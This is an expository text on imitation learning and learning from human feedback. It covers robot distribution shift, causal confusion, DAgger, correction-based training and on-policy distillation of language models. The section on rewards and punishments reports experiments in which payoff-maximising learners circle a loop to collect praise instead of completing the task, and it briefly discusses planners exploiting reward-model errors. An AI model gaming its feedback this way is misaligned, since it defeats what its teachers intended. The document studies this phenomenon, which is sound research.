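Simulation makes much larger tests possible. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and changes the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the object layout. Recent policies do very well on the original tasks and noticeably worse on the changed ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) report results on this benchmark, and *E0.5* (2026) reports a similar drop on 50 simulated two-arm tasks.

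| Source | Changed conditions | Success in familiar conditions | Success in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboSeed* | 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, one run each | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| *ΔWAM* | LIBERO-Plus, all seven kinds of change | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| *E0.5* | New backgrounds, clutter, lighting, table heights and instructions; about 100 runs per task | 89.3% | 79.9% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of change. The policy in *RoboSeed* succeeded in about 94 per cent of runs with new backgrounds and 95 per cent with new lighting, but in only 1,050 of 1,599 runs (66 per cent) with a moved camera and 942 of 1,550 (61 per cent) from a new starting position. It seems to have been much more reliable when the scene's appearance changed than when the task required different movements or the camera angle was different.

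These weaknesses vary a lot between policies. When the cameras were moved, *ΔWAM* scored 60.9 per cent, nearly 15 points below the best competing policy. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) picked three LIBERO-Plus tasks on which a widely used robot policy did especially badly when the camera or starting position changed. On one of them, putting a mug in a microwave, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.8 per cent of runs, and in 99.6 per cent after the researchers added a human operator's corrections to its prompt.

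The Toyota team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Changing the conditions lowered success on most tasks, but policies trained first on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations and then on the task held up better than policies trained on the task alone. In the team's simulated tests, the pretrained policies were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed ones.

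Driving policies also struggle in unusual traffic. *TerraTransfer* (2026) tested them in 88 simulated scenarios, including some where other cars drive into the learner's car. The best policy trained to imitate recorded driving got a combined driving score of 0.36, while a policy that learned from a simulated driver trained by self-play got 0.49. The recordings may have contained too few collisions for the first policy to learn how to avoid them.

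### Four causes and their signs

The same failure can have several causes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the robot may have moved too late. Developers need evidence from each component to tell which of these happened. Once they have ruled out faulty sensors and motors, four causes related to learning from demonstrations remain.

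| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-induced shift | The robot tilts a plate and doesn't know how to straighten it | Runs in the familiar kitchen start well and get worse after a small error; if someone puts the robot back on the teacher's path, it continues normally |
| Environment shift | The new dishwasher has a different rack | The robot works in the old kitchen but not the new one, and predicts the teacher's actions badly even on fresh demonstrations from the new kitchen |
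| A misleading cue | The robot opens the rack whenever the kitchen light is on, because the owner always worked in the evening | Switching the light changes the robot's action, although nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| Missing information | The owner remembers whether the dishes in the machine are clean, but the robot cannot tell from its camera | The teacher acts differently in situations that look identical to the learner, and would also fail with only the learner's sensors |

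Fresh demonstrations in the new kitchen help distinguish the two kinds of shift. If the policy predicts the teacher's actions well there but fails when it acts alone, its own errors are probably the problem. If it predicts them badly from the start, something about the new kitchen has affected its predictions.

A misleading cue can look like either kind of shift, so developers have to change only the suspected cue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull books from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of the target. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually appeared against a white background, and the policy came to associate that background with pulling horizontally. The researchers traced the failures to the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the training data. The robot then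 succeeded in 84 per cent of runs.

A failure can also have several causes. Cowling's arm had learned from the pauses that an arm at rest usually stays at rest. Cowling had also run the tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations. In brighter light, the same policies started moving in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2, so environment shift accounted for part of the failure.

### The brake light and causal confusion

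The best-known study of misleading cues, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), gives the example of a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The camera records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts the driver's action very well. A network can therefore learn to brake only when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the light is off and the car doesn't brake. A network trained with the dashboard hidden drives better because it has to use the pedestrian as its cue.

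De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in five simulated tasks by showing the learner the teacher's previous action. In three Atari games, they displayed it as a small number on the screen. Learners given this information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the learner that saw the number predicted held-out actions better than the learner that did not, but scored worse when it played.

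They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers that compared two policies, one of which saw the car's past positions. That policy predicted the recordings better, but on the simulated road it drove about half as far as the other and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Their remedy was to test which inputs matter. They trained one network that could act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ran it with different subsets and compared the rewards. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so they used a simple model to estimate each input's contribution instead of trying them all. On the simplest tasks, this found the right inputs after tens of runs. The method works best when each input represents one separate feature of the scene, and they tested it only in simplified settings.

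*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a way to detect some misleading inputs by varying the task's starting state. The method needs neither rewards nor further questions to the teacher, but the paper demonstrates it on only two simple control systems.

### Is it really about causes?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the learner in the 2019 experiments could see everything that influenced the teacher, so ordinary behaviour cloning would learn the right rule with enough varied data and a flexible enough network. They blame feedback instead. If the learner brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again. They repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, using better optimisation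 and different networks, and got reasonable results.

On this view, the brake light is an example of policy-induced shift, in which the learner's own action turns on the cue. Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden influence on the teacher would be different, because it could cause failures even with unlimited data.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found that learners given a history of observations often infer the teacher's previous action and repeat it. But a history can also supply missing information, such as whether the machine ran last night. *BPP* (2026) notes that adding a history still often makes robot policies worse, and that long histories contain irrelevant patterns other than past actions.

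Some misleading cues, such as the camera's viewpoint, are unrelated to the learner's own actions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a general robot policy on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. They also asked three policies trained on over a million demonstrations to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the training collection.

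Xing and colleagues attribute this to the way large collections combine recordings from separate laboratories. Suppose two laboratories share neither viewpoints nor tasks. The strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two laboratories, measured in bits and added up. If each laboratory uses one viewpoint and one task, D is 0 and the link is perfect. If each uses four viewpoints and four tasks equally often, D is 8 and the link falls to one third. More variety within each laboratory weakens the link but never removes it. To remove it, the laboratories can record the same tasks from the same viewpoints.

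Guo and colleagues describe a failure that no amount of data would fix. They added a small network to a trained robot policy to learn corrections from a human operator. If the network received the policy's proposed action as an input, training it was mathematically equivalent to learning the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the original policy succeeded in 57.5 per cent of runs, but only 40 per cent with this network added. When the network received only the size of the proposed movement, success rose to 95 per cent. Guo and colleagues call causal confusion and related problems "a standing hazard" of imitation learning.

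### When more demonstrations help

A robot cannot learn from more demonstrations in the same kitchen what to do in a different kitchen that requires different behaviour, as a later section proves. More demonstrations also cannot supply information that the robot's sensors miss. Spencer and colleagues divide policy-induced shift into three regimes, according to how well the learner can copy the teacher and which states the teacher visits. They assume unlimited data, so their analysis describes what demonstrations can achieve in principle.

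In the easy regime, the learner can represent the teacher's policy. More demonstrations then bring it closer to a perfect copy, which would have no errors to recover from. Spencer and colleagues found that many standard benchmarks are this easy. With 25 demonstrations, plain behaviour cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d against the teacher's 5,496, and matched the teacher at balancing a pole on a cart. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can recover from its own errors.

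In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the learner cannot copy the teacher exactly, but the teacher occasionally visits every state that the learner will reach. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the teacher visit the same state. If a plate is stuck crosswise in 5 per cent of the learner's steps and 0.1 per cent of the teacher's, and no other state has a higher ratio, C is 50. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of

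C·u·ε·T and ε·T²

where ε is the error rate in the teacher's states, T is the horizon, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher acts from then on. For a task of 1,200 steps with u = 1, the first limit is 24 times lower than the second.

The remedy here is to reweight the existing demonstrations. If a simulator shows which states the learner reaches, training can give the teacher's rare examples of stuck plates fifty times their normal weight. A network that cannot get everything right will then make fewer errors in the states the learner often reaches. If the weights are accurate, the limit no longer depends on C and becomes u·ε·T, where ε is now the weighted error rate. Spencer and colleagues could not show the benefit on the standard benchmarks because plain cloning already did so well on them.

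In the hard regime, the learner again cannot copy the teacher exactly, and its errors take it to states the teacher never visits. C is then infinite, and reweighting cannot help because there are no examples from those states to reweight. If the owner never gets a plate stuck, someone has to jam one on purpose, or wait until the robot jams one, and record how the owner frees it.

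## Asking the teacher to correct the learner's own mistakes

Recording how the teacher handles the learner's own mistakes is a form of *interactive imitation*, in which the teacher labels or corrects states that the learner itself reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the best-known algorithm for interactive imitation, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

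### DAgger, line by line

1. The teacher performs the task a few times, and software records the states and actions as the first dataset.
2. A training program fits a policy to the dataset, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
3. The learner attempts the task with this policy.
4. For every state the learner reached, the teacher names the action that the teacher would have taken there. The robot does not carry this action out.
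5. Software adds these pairs of state and action to the dataset and keeps all the old ones.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
7. The developers test the policies from all the rounds and keep the best.

Step 5 matters because each policy makes different mistakes. Suppose a car drifts to the right in one round, so the teacher labels nearly every state "steer left". A policy trained only on that round would always steer left, and in the next round the teacher would label nearly every state "steer right". A policy trained on all the rounds has to learn to steer away from both edges of the road.

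In an optional variant of step 3, the robot follows the teacher's choice on a fraction of its moves, perhaps half in the second round and a quarter in the third. This keeps the poor early policies from spending whole attempts in states that a better policy would never reach.

### Why the loss grows only linearly

In DAgger's bound, ε is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches by itself, whereas the classical quadratic bound for behaviour cloning uses the error rate in the states the teacher visits.

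The proof compares a series of hybrid attempts. In hybrid k, the learner acts for the first k steps and the teacher acts for the rest. Hybrid 0 is therefore the teacher alone, and hybrid T is the learner alone. Hybrids k−1 and k differ only in who acts at step k. If the learner picks the teacher's action there, the change costs nothing. Otherwise it costs at most u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher acts from then on. The learner disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of steps on average, so adding up the T changes gives

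extra cost of the learner ≤ u·T·ε

The number u is the *recoverability parameter*. Foster and colleagues define it through Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if the learner takes action a in state s and the teacher then finishes the task. The parameter is the largest value, over all states and actions, of

Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, a)

If the owner needs three steps to straighten a tilted plate, and no other mistake is worse, u is 3. With one error in 10,000 steps and a horizon of 1,200, the learner loses at most 0.36 steps per load. If a mistake can break a plate and ruin the whole load, u can be as high as 1,200, and the limit rises to 144 steps. This equals T²·ε, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than the classical one.

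The bound is useful only if DAgger finds a policy with a low ε. Ross and colleagues prove that it does, given enough rounds, if some single policy in the class could have predicted the teacher's labels well across all the rounds. Their proof uses a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that keep making predictions while the data change. Over many rounds, the average error of DAgger's successive policies, each measured on its own states, approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight, so at least one of them must do about that well. The proof requires a *strongly convex* loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss can have this shape for regularised linear models, but it generally does not for neural networks.

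### When corrections bring no advantage

Irreversible mistakes are not the only case in which DAgger's advantage disappears. Foster and colleagues compared it with behaviour cloning trained on the logarithmic loss. Leaving out constant factors, with n attempts and N policies in the class, the guarantees are

DAgger: lost reward ≤ u·T·ln N / n

Cloning with the logarithmic loss: lost reward ≤ R·ln N / n

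where R is again the largest total reward. When R equals T and u is 1, the two are the same. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, no interactive method can beat this kind of cloning in general, even in tasks where mistakes are easy to repair. This holds under the same conditions as their guarantee for cloning, such as a policy class that contains the teacher's policy. They still expect interaction to help in practice, and think that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

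The experiments by Ross and colleagues were far from these conditions. In one, a linear controller learned to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. When a person drove all the training laps, adding laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

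In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations contained no examples of standing right next to one. DAgger's later rounds included such examples, and the policy learned to get free. Mario then covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

The Mario teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner, a set of linear classifiers given only the screen as input, could hardly copy it. Corrections should help most when, as here, the learner is too simple to match the teacher.

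### Labelling every state or taking over the controls

In DAgger's original form, the teacher labels everything the learner did. The teacher can do this live, with a joystick that has no effect on the robot, or afterwards from a recording. Most robotics groups instead let the teacher watch and take over the controls when something goes wrong, a variant known as *human-gated DAgger*. Developers usually train a policy on demonstrations, then run it on the real robot while a person corrects its errors as they happen (Welte and Rayyes, 2025, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*).

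Taking over is more natural for the teacher, but the labels start only when the teacher takes control, so the steps that led to the mistake have none. An owner who always waits until a plate is stuck will teach the robot to free stuck plates, and it may go on jamming them. To teach it to avoid jams, the owner has to take over earlier. DAgger's bound doesn't directly apply, because it depends on the error rate in all the states the learner reaches, including those where the teacher saw no reason to step in.

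Developers also have to decide how often to retrain. In theory, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to u·T, which would be thousands for the dishwasher. But Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds for the kart, and recent robot projects have used one or two large ones.

It is less clear how much each correction should count. DAgger gives every labelled state the same weight, so the states the learner visits most often dominate the dataset. In the early Mario rounds, a great many examples showed Mario stuck in one place. Letting the teacher choose some of the actions made the data more varied, but improved the final distance only from 2,980 to 3,030. Leaving the teacher in control too often slowed learning noticeably.

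When the teacher takes over only occasionally, the problem is the reverse, and corrections make up too little of the data. A ten-second correction in a two-minute load is 100 steps out of 1,200, or 8 per cent. Counting each of those steps six times would raise their share to 35 per cent. If the weight is too high, though, the robot trains mostly on recoveries and may start to perform them when nothing is wrong.

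### What corrections cost

People steer partly by watching the effect of each movement and adjusting the next one. A teacher with a disconnected joystick cannot do this, because the kart does not respond. If the teacher steers left but the kart continues straight, the teacher has to judge how far to steer from a worsening position, without seeing whether the last label was too strong. The labels may therefore differ from what the same person would do when driving.

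Correcting the learner gets harder as the number of joints grows. Detailed models of the human hand have 20 to 25 independent movements, and few people could name the right value for each from a video. Welte and Rayyes report that interactive imitation is still rare for robot hands. They consider it crucial that the teacher can feel what the hand is touching, but found little research on devices that allow this.

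A teacher who takes over from a robot has to control it when it is already moving and making a mistake. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots partly on such corrections in *π*0.6*, and they call each intervention "a disruptive event". They found that even experts could not guarantee corrections of consistent quality, or improve subtle aspects of the behaviour such as its speed.

Interactive imitation also requires running a policy before it performs well. The racing game put the kart back on the track after each fall, but a robot in a kitchen has no automatic reset. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot where it can't continue its original plan, and that people have to supervise the attempts and reset the scene. Giving the teacher more control in early rounds reduces the danger, but it also means that fewer of the learner's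 own mistakes get into the data. Some learners decide when to call the teacher, which a later section covers.

### Robots that combine corrections with practice

Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their training method, Recap, uses demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts.

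1. The robot attempts the task. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a very low value.
3. Software uses these predictions to estimate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the learner's average behaviour in that state. If the prediction falls from 400 remaining steps to 330 during 50 steps of work, the robot has gained 20 steps. If it falls only to 380, the robot has lost 30.
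4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra line of text that marks the advantage of each action as positive or negative. In use, the text always asks for a positive one.

The last step avoids the problem of choosing weights, because the policy can learn from a bad action without being encouraged to repeat it. Amin and colleagues make an exception to step 3 for corrections, which they always mark as positive, whatever the value function predicts. They say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also say that experts sometimes don't.

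Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π*0.6* (2025) explains why the value function is needed. A robot may fail to insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it grasped the holder at a bad angle much earlier. A teacher who takes over during the insertion corrects the wrong step. A good value function would already have fallen when the robot made the bad grasp.

Three of the experiments ran for two rounds of data collection and retraining:

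| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Success above 90%; 50% more items folded per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice as many boxes per hour |

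The model also made espresso with a success rate above 90 per cent, and once made it for 13 hours straight. Its success rate at folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, was below 90 per cent. On both tasks, training on data from the robot's own attempts and corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with training only on earlier data and demonstrations.

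The folding results in the table came from practice and success labels alone. The box results came from practice and corrections together, so we can't tell from them how much the corrections added. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, while practice refines the details. People still had to judge the attempts, intervene and reset the scene.

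Other groups have used the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to a humanoid robot for shops, and trains its value function on the same mixture of demonstrations, corrections and autonomous attempts. In each round it restarts training from the original pretrained networks, as Amin and colleagues did, instead of continuing from the last round's. They found that this helped to prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

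Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), needed no separate training for each task. It learned from demonstrations, corrections, failed attempts and recordings from π*0.6's own training. Each recording had labels for its length, its quality from 1 to 5, and when the robot was making a mistake. When running the model, the developers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. The model matched the specialised versions of π*0.6 on their own tasks, and completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour. It did worse on all these tasks when trained without the labels or without the recordings of autonomous attempts. A robot can therefore learn from a large number of its own mistakes, provided that somebody labels them.

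Corrections alone are unlikely to make a robot much faster than the person who gives them. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network that learns on the robot, by reinforcement learning, to adjust the movements a large model proposes. Human corrections are optional. Training cut the median attempt at plugging in a network cable from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for a person operating the robot remotely. After training, half of the robot's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations. The training used 15 minutes of robot data but took two hours, mostly because of resets and other overhead.

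### Recovering without the teacher

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, object that relying on human corrections limits learning to the time the teacher has available. Their system, SAILOR, gets only ordinary demonstrations and a limited number of attempts in the environment, and must learn to recover from its mistakes without corrections. It adds two main components to a cloned policy. A *world model* predicts what will happen after a series of actions, and a *reward model* scores the predicted states by how much they resemble the teacher's.

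At each step, the cloned policy proposes its next eight actions. SAILOR generates 256 random variations of this plan, predicts the outcome of each with the world model, and scores them. A further network estimates how well things will go after the eighth action. SAILOR then generates new variations around the best ones and repeats the process. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan before observing the scene and planning again. If the gripper narrowly misses a cup, SAILOR can recover without a demonstration of that exact miss, as long as the world model can predict which movement would bring the gripper back to a state like those in the demonstrations.

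Training has three phases. In the first, the cloned policy makes attempts by itself, using about 20 per cent of the budget, and the new networks learn from these attempts and the demonstrations. The reward model learns to score the teacher's states high and the learner's low. In the second, the complete system makes further attempts, and all the new networks continue to learn from them. In the third, which runs at intervals during the second, the cloned policy learns to copy the plans that the search found. This is DAgger with the search as the teacher, and it saves the system from searching for the same recovery again.

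Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door and hanging up a tool, with three different numbers of demonstrations for each. SAILOR beat a policy cloned from the same demonstrations every time, and its lead was largest when there were few demonstrations. In a separate comparison, cloning stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations, and it still performed worse than SAILOR when given 200, about ten times as many as SAILOR had.

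A search this thorough might exploit errors in the reward model and find plans that score well without accomplishing anything. Jain and colleagues checked for this by using eight times as many variations as in training, and performance did not fall.

SAILOR uses the robot's time instead of the teacher's. The robot has to make many attempts and will fail in some of them, which matters little in a simulator but can break real plates. Its world model is reliable only near states that the teacher or the learner has visited. The system can recover from a near miss, but the experiments give no reason to expect the same after a move to a very different kitchen.

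### On-policy distillation of language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Ross and colleagues had already applied DAgger to a small problem of this kind, reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82 per cent of the letters right. One that also received the previous letter, always the correct one during training, got 83.6 per cent. With DAgger, the classifier was trained with its own guesses at the previous letter as input, including the wrong ones, and got 85.5 per cent.

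Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a stronger one. In ordinary distillation, the stronger model writes answers and the student learns to predict them, which is behaviour cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers. The stronger model then processes the student's text and computes, for each token, the probability it would itself have given that token at that point. A common loss is the average, over the student's own answers, of the sum over all tokens of

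ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student writes "17 × 6 = 112". It gave "112" a probability of 40 per cent, but the stronger model gives it 0.1 per cent, so that token adds about 6 to the sum. A token to which both models give 90 per cent adds nothing. Training makes tokens like "112" less likely, and the student gets a separate signal for every token it wrote, in the situations its own output produces.

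Using a stronger model as the teacher avoids several problems that corrections have in robotics. The stronger model can score a whole answer in one pass without writing anything, its labels don't get worse when it is not in control, and wrong answers in training cause no physical damage. The usual procedure generates fresh answers in each round and discards the old ones, which DAgger would keep. The procedure also needs access to the stronger model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their models.

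It still matters whether the student can recover from a mistake. Once the wrong product, "112", is in the text, the stronger model may give a fairly high probability to a next line that correctly adds 5 to get 117, because that line follows from what came before. The student learns to go back and correct the product only if the stronger model gives a reasonable probability to doing so. Correcting an early mistake takes a few extra tokens, but leaving it can spoil the rest of the answer.

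Researchers disagree about how much language models need this kind of training. In its announcement, Physical Intelligence treats compounding errors as a problem mainly for systems that act in an external environment, and less for language models. Jain and colleagues argue that predicting the next token was not enough even for language, and that developers needed interactive training to make the models robust. The results of Foster and colleagues suggest that both views can be right. A student model that can represent its teacher's policy may learn it well from the teacher's written answers alone. But developers usually distil into a much smaller model, which cannot match its teacher everywhere. On-policy training concentrates the smaller model's limited capacity on the text it will produce.

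## What people mean when they reward or punish a learner

A learner that gets only evaluative feedback, such as presses of a "good" or "bad" button, has to work out what the teacher meant. In experiments, people usually don't seem to intend each press as a reward for the learner to maximize, which is the obvious way to treat it in reinforcement learning.

### A payoff or a comment

Suppose the owner says "good" when the robot opens the dishwasher. On the *payoff* reading, the praise is valuable in itself, and the robot should try to get as much as it can. On the *comment* reading, the praise is information that opening the door was right at that moment. A robot that treats praise as a payoff may open and close the door all evening if that gets more praise than loading the plates. It would have no reason to do this if it treated praise as a comment.

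The two readings call for different learners. A payoff learner estimates the total feedback that each action will lead to,

Q(s, a) = f + γ · (the highest Q available in the next state)

where f is the feedback for the action and γ is the discount factor, and then picks the action with the highest total. A comment learner estimates which policy the teacher has in mind. It works out how probable the feedback so far would be under each candidate policy, and gives more weight to the policies that explain it best. It never adds up future feedback.

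The simplest agents that learn from a trainer's comments count them. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a method called Advise, in which a trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong" and gives the correct label with probability C. If an action starts with even odds of being right and receives Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, its odds become (C/(1−C)) to the power Δ. If C is 80 per cent and Δ is 3, the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1.

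People can treat feedback as a comment on what they did and learn from it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work. A learner who treated praise only as a payoff would eventually stop, because the praise has stopped.

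Treating feedback as comments on single steps limits what the learner can do, though. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that a payoff for reaching a goal lets a learner find routes the teacher doesn't know, or a new route when the old one is blocked. Comments on single steps teach only the teacher's route. Payoffs would therefore be more useful after the environment changes, if teachers' feedback worked as payoffs.

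### The dog, the path and the garden

The two readings lead to the same behaviour when the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, or when γ is 0. To tell them apart, Ho, Littman and colleagues needed a multi-step task in which the learner could return to where it had been (*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 2015).

They used a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk two tiles up and two tiles right to its house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are a garden it should avoid. After each move, the teacher sets a slider between −1 (a mild electric shock) and +1 (a few treats). Scolding is at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at +0.5.

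A teacher who comments on each move will praise steps along the path towards the house, scold steps into the garden or within it, and praise the dog for leaving the garden. The dog can then walk this loop:

| Step | Move | Feedback | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Right, along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Down, into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
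| 5 | Down, within the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Left, back onto the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back at the start and has gained 1.0. If it goes straight to the house, it earns 2.5 from three praises and the treats at the door, and the attempt ends. If it walks the loop once first, it earns 3.5, and if it walks the loop ten times, 12.5. Without discounting, a payoff learner with unlimited time should never go in, however many treats are waiting, because each lap adds another 1.0.

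With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 and going straight into the house about 2.5. At γ = 0.9 the two are nearly equal, but a shorter loop through one garden tile, with three praises and one scolding, is still worth more than going straight in. Harsher punishment would not easily fix this, because even a full shock for both garden steps only lowers the six-step loop's value to zero. The teacher would also have to praise the dog less for steps it already knows.

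In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback to 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, so every possible move came up once. For 36 of the 39, the feedback for the six moves in the loop added up to more than zero, and the average was +1.20. About nine in ten also thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. Most people therefore gave feedback that, by their own account, a payoff-seeking dog would want to receive again.

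People differed in how they judged single moves. Seventeen praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised almost any move on the path, even one that led away from the house, so a payoff learner could keep earning praise by walking back and forth. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to recognise that all path tiles were alike. Only one person's feedback suited a payoff learner.

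In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog for eight simulated days, to test whether they would remove the loop over time. The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance so that it appeared to improve, was perfect on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The total feedback was still positive for 24 of the 37, with an average of +0.67.

### Learners that respond to the teacher

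Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalysed these data and ran further experiments. One possible objection to the original slider was that it mixed payoffs, such as treats, with comments, such as "Good dog!". They therefore gave 40 people a slider with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a slider with only words. In the physical group, 36 people gave feedback with at least one positive loop, as did 35 in the verbal group.

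Longer training weakened the effect. When the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, the average total was +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. So the effect may partly be a feature of early training, although the teachers still praised correct steps.

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments in which 540 people taught algorithms that did respond to feedback, four of them payoff learners and two comment learners. The algorithms appeared on screen as dogs, or as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the complete task to comment learners. Payoff learners tended to go round collecting praise instead of finishing.

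Payoff learners could learn the task. A simulated teacher could teach all six algorithms by giving a large reward at the goal and punishing the learner for entering the garden or walking backwards. But the human teachers did not reduce their praise when a payoff learner exploited it, and they had less success with the algorithms that were better at finding rewards.

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues had about 750 people teach a dog to walk right, towards a door, from every tile of a four-tile corridor. The dog began next to the door, so the teacher had to get it to walk left before teaching it to come back.

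| Learner | Dogs taught successfully |
|---|---|
| Payoff learner that counts only immediate feedback (γ = 0) | 47–51% |
| Payoff learner with γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Comment learners | 26–33% |

The payoff learner with γ = 0 is close to a comment learner, since it also ignores future feedback. The main difference is that it forgets faster. After each new signal, it kept only 10 per cent of its old estimate, whereas the comment learners added up or averaged all their past feedback. If a teacher has praised the dog three times for going left, one equally strong scolding reverses the payoff learner's estimate, while a learner that adds up feedback needs three scoldings to return to neutral. This faster forgetting probably explains much of the gap in a task where the teacher has to undo earlier lessons. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond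 strongly to the latest feedback.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

Storing each piece of feedback as a permanent judgment of an action also assumes that the teacher would judge the same action the same way later. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each person was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples.

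In the first two attempts, the bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback for the first step of that third attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
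| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant, but the "bad" group differed from both.

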